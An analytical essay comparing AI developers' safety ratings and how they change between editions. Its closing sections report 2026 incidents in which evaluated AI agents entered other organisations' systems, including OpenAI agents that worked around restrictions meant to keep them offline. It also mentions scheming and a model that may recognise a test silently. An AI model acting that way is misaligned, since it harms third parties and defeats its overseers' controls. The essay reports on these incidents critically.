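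| Company | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% (1st) | 34% (1st) | 2.64 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 17% (3rd) | 33% (2nd) | 2.10 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 21% (2nd) | 20% (4th) | 1.76 (3rd) |
| Meta | 5% (4th) | 21% (3rd) | 1.06 (5th) |
| xAI | 3% (5th) | 16% (5th) | 1.23 (4th) |

The SaferAI figures come from the later paper by Stelling and colleagues, who rescored frameworks that changed during their study. The July figures differ from these by at most two points and rank the developers in the same order.

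### What AI Lab Watch scores

AI Lab Watch lists actions that would reduce extreme risks from AI and uses public information to judge how far each company has taken them. It groups the actions into seven categories:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
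| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scheming means a model pretends to share its developer's aims and undermines safety measures to gain power. Extreme security means protecting a model's weights and code even from the most capable state hackers. The planning category covers what a company would do if dangerous capabilities arrived soon and safety turned out to be hard.

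Stein-Perlman weighted each category by its current importance for safety and by how much the available evidence reveals about it. Scheming, misuse and security together make up 45% of the total, but no company scored above 12% on any of them. Nearly all the difference between the companies' total scores therefore comes from the other four categories.

He calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and endorses the written assessments more than the numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that introduced this version, he wrote that he mostly sees the scorecard as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site showed so many numbers, the answer was that they were much better than nothing.

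### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A rank correlation expresses the agreement between two rankings as one number. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The usual version, Spearman's, works like this for *n* companies:

1. Take the difference between each company's positions in the two rankings.
2. Square these differences and add them up to get *D*.
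3. The correlation is 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

With five companies, this simplifies to 1 − *D*/20.

AI Lab Watch and SaferAI agree on the positions of Anthropic and xAI. They differ by one place on OpenAI, one on Meta and two on Google DeepMind, so *D* = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and the correlation is

1 − 6/20 = 0.7.

AI Lab Watch and the Index give Anthropic the same rank and differ by one place on each of the other four companies, so *D* = 4 and the correlation is 0.8. SaferAI and the Index differ by two places on Meta and by one each on Google DeepMind and xAI, so *D* = 6 and the correlation is again 0.7.

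With only five companies, even correlations this high can arise by chance. There are 120 ways to order five companies, so a rater who ordered them at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching another rater exactly. Statisticians usually count the exact reverse as equally surprising, which makes the chance of a perfect correlation in either direction 2/120, or 1.7%. The chance of a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction is 10/120, or 8.3%, so only a perfect correlation passes the usual 5% test. The chance rises to 13% for a correlation of at least 0.8 and 23% for at least 0.7.

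Failing the test means that the sample is too small to rule out luck, not that the raters disagree. Adding one company can change the result. AI Lab Watch and the Index both rated DeepSeek too, and put it below the other five. Including it raises their correlation from 0.80 to 0.89 and lowers the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance from 13% to about 3%, even though their ratings of the original five are the same.

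A rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. SaferAI's one-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind counts as much as the 12 points between OpenAI and Meta. An ordinary correlation, which uses the actual scores, is 0.72 between AI Lab Watch and SaferAI, 0.92 between AI Lab Watch and the Index, and 0.86 between SaferAI and the Index.

A full repeat for 2026 isn't possible because Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025. The July 2026 edition of the Index puts the five companies in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI. This order has a rank correlation of 0.9 with both SaferAI's paper and AI Lab Watch's 2025 scorecard. But this compares 2026 grades with ratings based on 2025 evidence, so differences may reflect changes at the companies as well as disagreement between raters. SaferAI's July 2026 update would make a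 better comparison.

### Why raters disagree

Raters of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct have had this problem for longer. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG rating agencies' scores for several hundred companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The researchers sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories, which allowed them to divide the disagreement by cause:

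- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency might include a company's lobbying, for instance, while another leaves it out.
- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two agencies might both rate how a company treats its workers, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits.
- Weight accounted for 6%. The agencies attach different importance to the same category.

"Aggregate Confusion", a study of ESG ratings, also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company seemed to influence the scores it gave that company in particular categories. This could happen with the AI Safety Index too, since one reviewer may grade the same company in several domains.

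The ordinary correlations between the AI raters are higher than those for ESG, but with only five companies this is weak evidence that AI raters agree better. The sample is also too small to estimate how much each cause contributes to disagreement. Distinguishing the causes can still help explain a particular disagreement, such as the one over Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scores Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score.

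Much of this comes from what each rating covers. SaferAI rates only safety frameworks. In July 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Index also saw little difference between the two companies' frameworks, giving both a D+, but they graded Google DeepMind higher in all five other domains. About 4 of the roughly 16 points that separate the companies on AI Lab Watch come from safety research, which SaferAI doesn't count.

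The largest part of AI Lab Watch's gap, nearly 8 points, comes from risk assessment, and this looks more like a difference in measurement. Both raters assess whether a company understands how its models could become dangerous. SaferAI looks for a written commitment to work this out, and it gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of any company. In its framework, Meta commits to mapping the possible causes of each catastrophe and includes concrete scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. AI Lab Watch instead looks for tests and experiments on actual models, and it gave Meta 1%.

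One could also call this a difference of scope, if a plan and a completed test count as separate subjects. Either way, the two scores are compatible, because Meta may have described the dangers well but published very little evidence that it had tested for them.

Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead in their rating to its commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release. They also note that Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

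### When weights decide the order

Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so it would come out ahead under any choice of weights.

In SaferAI's rating, the weights do decide. Meta leads on risk identification (23% to 22%), analysis (27% to 21%) and governance (15% to 12%), while Google DeepMind leads on treatment (27% to 20%). With a quarter of the weight on each dimension, the totals are

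- Meta: (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) / 4 = 21.25
- Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 27 + 12) / 4 = 20.5.

Someone who thinks safeguards matter most might put 40% of the weight on treatment and 20% on each of the others. Google DeepMind would then be ahead:

- Meta: 0.2 × (23 + 27 + 15) + 0.4 × 20 = 21.0
- Google DeepMind: 0.2 × (22 + 21 + 12) + 0.4 × 27 = 21.8.

An even smaller change in the weights would put Google DeepMind first. If the other three dimensions stay equal to one another in weight, treatment only has to count for slightly more than 32% of the total. Weighting treatment at 32% is a reasonable default, as equal weights are, because treatment makes up roughly that share of SaferAI's 65 criteria.

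The order of Meta and xAI on AI Lab Watch also depends on the weights. They have the same scores in five of the seven categories. Meta scored 28% for safety research and nothing for sharing information on risks, while xAI scored the reverse. Meta is ahead only because research has a weight of 14% and information sharing has a weight of 8%. If Stein-Perlman had swapped those weights, xAI would have ranked above Meta and the other three companies would have kept their places.

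That swap would also have changed how well the raters appear to agree. AI Lab Watch's rank correlation with the Index would have risen from 0.8 to 0.9, and its correlation with SaferAI would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.5. These are large changes for one debatable choice about two low-scoring companies. They are consistent with the ESG finding that weights explain little of the disagreement overall, because weights matter mainly where companies' scores are already close.

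### Shared evidence

Agreement between two raters is more convincing if they gathered their evidence separately, but these raters shared some of it. For the safety frameworks domain of its 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied from its own ratings. The domain's four indicators have the same names in the July 2025 edition. For the existential safety domain, the Institute used AI Lab Watch's tracker of technical safety research and added newer papers and companies that the tracker didn't cover.

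The Institute's reviewers did their own grading, so they could judge SaferAI's evidence differently, but they might also repeat SaferAI's mistakes. For example, if SaferAI overlooked a clause in which xAI promises to use outside testers, it would give xAI a lower score. The reviewers might do the same because the clause was missing from their grading sheets. The two ratings would then agree more closely, even though both were wrong.

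The 2026 Index would rank Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the same order without the two domains affected by the shared material, safety frameworks and existential safety. This holds for any domain scores consistent with the published letter grades. So the shared material probably doesn't explain the Index's ranking of these five. But the Index's framework grades are a poor check on SaferAI's scores, because both assess the same documents under the same headings.

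All three raters also depend heavily on what companies publish. If a company exaggerated its testing in a model card, AI Lab Watch and the Index could both give it credit, even if neither copied the other. A review by an assessor with inside access would be a better check.

### Are companies within one rating comparable?

Even a single rater may not have comparable evidence on every company. Suppose two developers run the same ten tests for dangerous capabilities, but one publishes all ten results and the other publishes two. A rater who uses public evidence will score the second developer lower. It's legitimate to mark a company down for secrecy, especially if outsiders need the results, but the score won't show whether the company skipped the tests or ran them without publishing the results.

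Raters also handle missing information differently. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade how much companies spend on protecting model weights. AI Lab Watch does grade security, which counts for 12% of the total, but no company scored above 5% for it. Leaving the subject out can hide a serious weakness, and giving a zero can make it look as if a company lacks a practice it merely hasn't disclosed.

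The Institute's survey adds evidence only about companies that reply. Most of its questions are about whistleblowing or outside testing before release, so a company that doesn't reply may look worse, especially on governance and risk assessment. xAI's governance grade fell from a D to an F in 2026, the first year the company didn't return the survey, though other things may have caused the fall. The Institute could publish two grades for each company, one based only on public material and one that also uses the survey. Readers could then compare all nine companies on the same kind of evidence.

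Chinese companies are even harder to compare with the others, partly because Chinese law already covers some of what the Index looks for in voluntary promises. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute cautioned that self-governance and information sharing are also much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The 2026 edition gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain. The July 2025 panel had nobody based in China, but the 2026 panel includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

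These changes should help reviewers understand why a Chinese company has published little, but not how well it follows the law. A legal duty to report incidents is stronger than a voluntary promise if the authorities enforce it, but may be weaker if they don't. Comparisons among the Chinese companies are therefore probably more reliable than comparisons with American ones. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek face much the same national rules, so the gap between Z.ai's 0.88 and DeepSeek's 0.47 is presumably due more to the companies than to the rules.

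Companies also release their models in different ways. A developer that runs a hosted model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. It loses most of that control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download. AI Lab Watch's misuse category covers only models that customers reach through the developer's own service, and its security category covers keeping weights secret. A company that publishes its best model's weights could earn almost no points in these two categories, which make up 24% of the total score.

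This had little effect on AI Lab Watch's results. Anthropic, which gained the most from the two categories, got less than 2 of its 27 points from them. Meta and DeepSeek, which released open-weight models, scored zero on both, but so did xAI and Microsoft. The five shared companies would rank in the same order without these categories.

It isn't clear that raters should adjust for openness. If nobody can recall an open-weight model after discovering a dangerous flaw, a lower score may reflect a real difference in risk. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in one set of tests of how models behave as autonomous agents. But a rater who asks only about controls on hosted models will miss the precautions that an open developer can take. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Meta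 invest in safeguards that are hard to remove from a downloaded model, and it would be fairer to score those.

### What a buyer can infer from the scores

A wide gap within one rating is informative if the higher-rated company leads in every dimension. In SaferAI's rating, Anthropic scores at least 16 points higher than Cohere in each of the four dimensions, so no choice of weights would reverse their order. A business choosing between them can reasonably conclude that Anthropic has published much stronger commitments on catastrophic risk, but not that Anthropic's model would make fewer mistakes with the business's invoices or that Cohere would be careless with the business's data. If the gap is between an American and a Chinese company, or between one that answered a survey and one that didn't, the buyer should also find out how much of the gap comes from missing evidence.

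Buyers should usually treat a narrow gap as a tie and compare category scores instead. In SaferAI's rating, Anthropic leads OpenAI by only 34% to 33%, but Anthropic scored higher on governance and treatment, and OpenAI on identification and analysis. A buyer who cares most about who can halt a dangerous release would look at governance, where Anthropic leads by 14 points. News reports can get positions wrong, so it's also worth checking the rater's own table. NDTV's report on the 2026 Index swapped DeepSeek and Z.ai, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

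Scores from two different raters should never go on one scale. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both scored OpenAI far higher than Microsoft, SaferAI by 33% to 18% and AI Lab Watch by 17% to 3%. But comparing Microsoft's score from SaferAI with OpenAI's from AI Lab Watch would make Microsoft look slightly ahead. The sound comparison is between each rater's ranking of the same companies. Here the agreement is fairly persuasive, because SaferAI scored what the companies had promised in their frameworks, while AI Lab Watch looked mostly at what they had done.

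## How is a new rating compared with an earlier one?

A company's score can change between two editions of a rating even if the company behaves as before. Scores change for five common reasons, and a rater needs a different check for each.

| What changed | Example | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | The company starts testing models before its own staff use them | Find dated evidence, such as two versions of a policy |
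| Disclosure | The company publishes a whistleblowing policy it has had for years | Ask when the practice began |
| Method | The rater drops ten indicators and adds five | Score the old evidence under the new method, or compare only the shared indicators |
| Assessors | A strict reviewer replaces a lenient one | Compare only the grades of people who served both times |
| Standard | Reviewers expect more because models have become more dangerous | Mix some old evidence in with the new and see if it still earns the same grade |

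Suppose a rater gives a developer called Larkfield 40% one year and 50% the next, after changing its method. The rater rescores the first year's evidence under the new method and gets 46%. So 6 of the 10 added points come from the change in method and 4 from the new evidence. If Larkfield had already been doing half of the things that earned those 4 points but hadn't disclosed them, only about 2 points reflect better practice.

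The staff could also score the new evidence under the old method. If they got 48%, the new evidence would account for 8 points of the increase and the new method for 2. The two answers differ because the old method gave more credit for the things Larkfield improved. Both answers are valid, so a careful rater would publish both.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) was the first edition. The Institute has changed the indicators, the companies and the panel in every edition since.

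| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
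| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| Average of all companies | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Average of the six in every edition | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The six companies rated in every edition gained 0.38 points on average, most of it between the first two editions. The average over all companies was almost the same in July 2026 as in December 2024 because the Institute added three companies in between, and all three scored low.

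That was also when the method changed most. The Institute cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and replaced the domain for transparency and communication with one for information sharing. In seven months, OpenAI's grade in this part of the index rose from D- to B, and Anthropic's from D+ to A-. If the Institute rounds domain scores down to a letter, as it appears to do with overall scores, this part accounted for about half of OpenAI's overall gain and at least 60% of Anthropic's. A jump of two letters at several companies at once looks more like a change in what the reviewers were grading than a change in the companies, though the companies may have become more open.

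The Institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), announced the July 2025 results. Its title could suggest that Google DeepMind's score had fallen. OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind, but Google DeepMind's score had risen from 1.55 to 1.76. That rise came entirely from information sharing, the redesigned domain. Over the other five domains, Google DeepMind's average fell from about 1.6 to about 1.5, while OpenAI's rose from about 1.4 to 1.9. OpenAI therefore overtook Google DeepMind whether or not the redesigned domain is counted, but Google DeepMind's own score rose only if it is.

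For December 2025, the Future of Life Institute made smaller changes. It dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attack, because nobody could repeat them on newer models, and used the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks instead. It added three indicators on voluntary commitments. It also moved companies' positions on AI legislation from the governance domain to information sharing.

That move may explain why Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B- in the same edition in which the Institute praised the company for better governance and for sharing more about its whistleblowing policy. The Institute considered Anthropic relatively supportive of AI legislation, so the move probably removed a strong item from the company's governance grade. Two new reviewers had also joined the panel.

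Reviewers can also change the method without anyone announcing it. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that grades for current harms had fallen considerably, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. OpenAI's grade in that domain fell from B to C-. The domain had no indicator for incidents until July 2026, so reviewers had apparently started counting incidents before then. When the Institute added the indicator, OpenAI's grade rose to C.

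DeepSeek's grades are the hardest to explain by the company's conduct. It went from F to D and back to F within a year, and throughout that time it had no published safety framework and did not answer the survey. Its best grade came in the edition that first gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. The Institute also noted at the time that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about risk, but this change seems too small to explain why the score nearly tripled.

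### Did OpenAI get worse in 2026?

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute marked the change with a downward arrow. The underlying score fell by only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, but that took it below the 2.3 boundary between the two grades. If one reviewer had scored OpenAI differently, the grade might not have changed.

The two editions are unusually similar, which makes it possible to test some of the other explanations. The Institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use, both in the domain for current harms. OpenAI's grade in that domain went up, so the new indicators didn't obviously cause the fall. Its average over the other five domains fell by between 0.02 and 0.17 points, depending on where its scores lay within each letter grade.

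Part of that fall could come from the panel. Two of the eight reviewers left and one joined. Suppose that everyone graded every domain, that the two who left had been more generous than the others by some amount *g*, and that the newcomer graded like those who stayed. Every company's score would then drop by

2*g* / 8 = *g* / 4.

A difference of an eighth of a letter would account for all of OpenAI's fall. Seven of the eight companies in both editions lost points, and a difference of two-thirds of a letter would account for the average fall of 0.16 across the eight. The Institute could settle this without revealing anyone's grades by publishing averages for the six reviewers who served both times. Four people (Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell) have served on all four panels, so it could also publish a consistent series back to 2024.

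Grades may also fall because reviewers apply a tougher standard. In risk assessment, six of the eight companies got lower grades. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped from B to C+, even though OpenAI moved past Anthropic into first place. Either most of the industry became less careful in seven months or the reviewers expected more. The 2026 survey also asked about companies' financial ties to their outside testers, and reviewers then criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for paying their testers. A company could have lost marks in this domain for an arrangement it already had in 2025.

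The change in letter grade is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's conduct got worse. Some of its conduct may have worsened, but showing this would require specific facts, such as the text of its safety framework.

The larger changes are also hard to interpret. NDTV reported that Meta had climbed two places and xAI had dropped three. Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December 2025, but Meta's gain of 0.22 and xAI's loss of 0.52 are too large to be rounding. Meta answered the survey in 2026 after ignoring both 2025 editions, while xAI stopped answering. Meta had also published a fuller framework, and reviewers cited reports that xAI's Grok had produced sexual images of minors. Both companies probably changed in ways that matter, but their scores also reflect whether they answered the survey.

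### SaferAI's change of scale

SaferAI's first two sets of ratings can't be compared with each other, because between 2024 and 2025 it switched from a five-point scale to percentages and from assessing all public documents to assessing only safety frameworks.

News coverage in July 2025 reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored lower than in 2024. The 2024 ratings were out of 5 and the 2025 ratings were percentages, so comparing them requires converting one scale into the other. If 2 out of 5 is treated as 40%, a later score of 34% looks like a fall. But the steps on the two scales may not match. A document that got 50% in 2025 might have got a 2 or a 3 in 2024.

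The change in which evidence counts matters more, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish a lot of safety research, which could earn credit in 2024 but not in 2025. Either company could have lost points without changing its practices. A reported fall therefore means at most that the company's framework alone scored lower in 2025 than all its published material did in 2024. SaferAI could find out how much of the fall was real by scoring the 2024 frameworks against the 2025 criteria.

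SaferAI has sound evidence of change on a smaller scale. Stelling and colleagues used the same criteria to rescore frameworks that companies revised during the study, so xAI's lower mark after it dropped its promise of outside tests reflects the new text. SaferAI updated its ratings again in October 2025 and July 2026. If it kept the same criteria, those updates could start a series of ratings that can be compared over time.

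### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has run since 2023, and its average score rose sharply and then fell back. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give the history:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 100, heavily revised |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
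| Evidence | Public information the team collected | Reports the companies submitted | Company reports for 7; the team's own search for 6 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Top score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

In 2024 the indicators stayed the same but the evidence changed. Companies had to submit reports, in which they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If each of those indicators earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, so new disclosure explains most of the 21-point rise. The rise is a gain in transparency, but not evidence that companies changed how they build models. For example, several companies gained credit by clarifying that they don't use human labour to create training data.

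The 2025 drop is harder to interpret because the team rewrote the indicators to reflect how companies now build models. Companies disclose very little about training data, and twelve of the indicators cover how they acquire it, including the top five sources for each method. The team also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI got only 14.

The average score still falls when newcomers are excluded. Wan and colleagues list six returning companies that lost points: Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Their average loss was 15.5 points, close to the 17-point fall in the overall average. But harder questions would lower returning companies' scores too. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

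The six companies rated in all three years were scored on the same new indicators, so the differences between their falls in score are more informative than the average fall. Amazon lost 2 points, which shows that the new indicators didn't automatically lower a company's score by dozens of points. Meta went from the highest score of the six in 2023 to the lowest in 2025. The new indicators may explain part of that change, but they could explain all of it only if they suited Meta's rivals much better than Meta.

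The best evidence that a developer has regressed comes from comparing facts instead of scores. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. This comparison doesn't require a common scale, and it shows that AI21 became less open about this subject even though its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

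### Follow-up engagements

An assessor who returns to the same developer can avoid many of these problems by examining the same systems again. Suppose Larkfield's auditor, who once spent three days on documents and passed all 40 security controls, returns a year later for three months with access to the systems, and only 22 controls pass. Larkfield's security may have worsened, but the auditor's far better access could also explain the drop.

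The auditor can separate the two effects by repeating the original three-day document check alongside the new inspection. If 38 controls pass on paper, the result under the old method fell by only 2, and a document check can't detect the other 16 failures. The auditor could then use system logs to find out how many of those 16 controls were already missing the year before. If the logs don't go back that far, the auditor should report that the two years can't be compared on those controls.

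A follow-up should also start from the problems the last assessor left open. METR's first review of Anthropic, for example, ended with three significant issues, including whether the model might recognise a test without saying so. A later reviewer could mark each issue as resolved, still open, no longer relevant or not examined. Without the last label, a reader might assume that an issue missing from the new report had been resolved. METR has since reviewed a newer Claude model, and a reassuring answer about the old model may not hold for the new one.

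An assessor retesting a fix needs to try new variants of the original attack as well as the attack itself, because engineers may have blocked little more than its exact wording. The assessor also needs enough attempts to distinguish an improvement from chance. If attackers get past a safeguard in 10 of 200 attempts before a fix and 4 of 200 after it, the failure rate has dropped from 5% to 2%, but a drop that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the fix had no effect. With 1,000 attempts each time, the same drop would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

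The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests by this government body, which has evaluated leading models since November 2023. Over such a period, a tester's tools and skills may change as much as the models. Suppose a team needed one hour to defeat an old model's safeguards and now needs five hours to defeat a new model's, so the new safeguards look five times as strong. If the team's current tools would break the old model in 15 minutes, the improvement is actually twentyfold. If the team has lost its best people and would now need four hours to break the old model, there is hardly any improvement. The team has to attack the old model again to find out, which requires the developer to keep it available.

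It is unclear whether METR or the UK AI Security Institute has a published policy on carrying findings forward, retesting fixes or repeating old tests. Without one, evaluators may decide afresh in each report what counts as progress. Illinois's annual audits will make such a policy more important from 2028, especially if developers change auditors and the new firm doesn't get the old one's working papers.

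### Do companies improve after a poor rating?

Raters hope to change companies as well as describe them. When the first AI Safety Index came out, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on its panel, said it could "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches".

Environmental ratings provide some evidence that being rated may lead companies to improve. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred companies, using the expansion of one agency's ratings as a natural experiment. Companies with poor ratings tended to improve more than others, particularly where improvement was cheap or promised larger benefits. The comparison with other companies matters because an unusually low score is often followed by a higher one through luck alone.

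Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI gave TIME no comment on the December 2024 grades. Companies have since become somewhat more responsive, at least to the survey. Three of seven answered it in July 2025, five of eight in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026.

Whistleblowing policies are the best example of a change that a rating may have caused. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that only OpenAI had published its policy, after the press revealed restrictive clauses. The Institute recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta publish theirs. By December Anthropic had promised to, and by July 2026 it had. The timing is consistent with the recommendation having had an effect, though Anthropic may have had other reasons.

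By July 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still hadn't published the documents the Institute had requested from them. In July 2025 the Institute had also asked Zhipu AI and DeepSeek to publish safety frameworks, and neither had done so a year later. Companies therefore met one of the six requests for a specific document in full. All six are easy to check, and publishing a document takes much less work than changing how a company develops its models.

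Low grades did not generally lead to higher ones either. Of the five companies with a D or D- in December 2025, only Meta scored higher in July 2026. The Transparency Index had a stronger effect in 2024, when companies set up internal procedures to prepare their reports, but some of the disclosures didn't last. Wan and colleagues suggest this may be because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. That would fit the 2025 ranking, in which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle.

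### The weakening of pause pledges

A pledge to pause is much more expensive to keep than a whistleblowing policy. In its strongest form, a company promises to stop developing or releasing a model if the model becomes dangerous before adequate safeguards are ready, whatever its competitors do. The Future of Life Institute reports that four companies had retreated from such pledges by mid-2026:

- Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally, in the policy that took effect in February 2026, with a promise to consider pausing that depends on its competitors.
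- OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.
- Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also weakened its commitments, though the Institute gives less detail.

One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell went further and said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That seems too strong a reading of the policies, because a clause that lets a company proceed when a rival has already gone ahead removes a promise not to release an unsafe model but is not a plan to release one.

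The grades for safety frameworks barely reflect the retreat. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-, while OpenAI's stayed at C+ and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Reviewers credited Anthropic's new policy for its detail, its outside reviews of risk reports and its checks on whether the company follows its own procedures. The policy as a whole may well have improved. But Anthropic gave up its most demanding commitment in the same period, and someone who followed only the grades would have concluded that its commitments had become stronger.

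The ratings may still have had an effect despite these retreats, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. The retreats are consistent with Chatterji and Toffel's finding that companies respond more where improving costs less. Publishing a policy costs Anthropic little, whereas a pause could lose it customers, investors and market position. Anthropic also risked little in the ranking, because it led OpenAI by 0.36 points in December 2025 and could have dropped a full letter grade in two of the six domains and still ranked first.

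The Institute has recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their retreats. A future edition could print the old and new clauses side by side to show whether they have. Reporting this separately would prevent a better grade for the rest of the framework from obscuring it.

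## Do higher-rated AI developers have fewer incidents?

No published study seems to compare AI developers' safety ratings with their later incidents, so nobody yet knows whether SaferAI's percentages or the AI Safety Index's grades predict incidents.

Some researchers assume that safer companies have fewer incidents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulated market in which a provider's chance of an incident falls with its investment in safety and rises with its market share. One factor is 1 minus 1.5 times the share of its investment that goes to safety. Another is 0.3 plus 1.5 times its market share. Leaving out the model's other terms, two providers might compare like this:

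- 40% of investment on safety, 40% of the market: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- 20% of investment on safety, 10% of the market: 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315.

In the simulation, the first provider invests twice as large a share in safety but still has more incidents, because far more people use its products. The simulation can't show that safety spending works, because its designers assumed that it does.

### The intrusions of 2026

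In 2026, four developers acknowledged that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission while taking part in research or security tests. In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information.

OpenAI's case was the most serious. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that roughly 700 of its agents took part in an evaluation that ended in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents worked around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI has attributed the breach to misaligned behaviour. Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their cases to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet.

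| Developer (Index rank) | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (1st) | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI (2nd) | 8–13 July | After about a week | 21 July |
| Google (3rd) | May | Late July | September |
| Meta (4th) | Unclear | Probably late July | August |

Anthropic's dates come from its own *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Reuters found the one-week delay at OpenAI, and Moon (2026) relayed the finding in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.

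The incidents were disclosed in a different order from the one in which they happened. Anthropic's earliest intrusion came a month before Google's, although Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* calls Google's case the first of its kind.

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the July 2026 Index on 3 June. Google's intrusions and at least the first of Anthropic's had already happened by then, so the grades can't count as predictions of them. Neither company knew about these intrusions, though, so they can't have influenced the grades. They can still help show whether ratings and incidents are correlated. Of the four cases, only OpenAI's clearly came after the cut-off. One case is almost no evidence, because a company picked at random from the nine would rank first or second 22% of the time.

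### The top four of nine

If no other developer had such a case, the developers that did are exactly the top four companies in the Index. There are 126 ways to choose four companies from nine, so if rank had nothing to do with intrusions, this would happen by chance 1 time in 126 (0.8%). At face value, higher-rated developers had more incidents.

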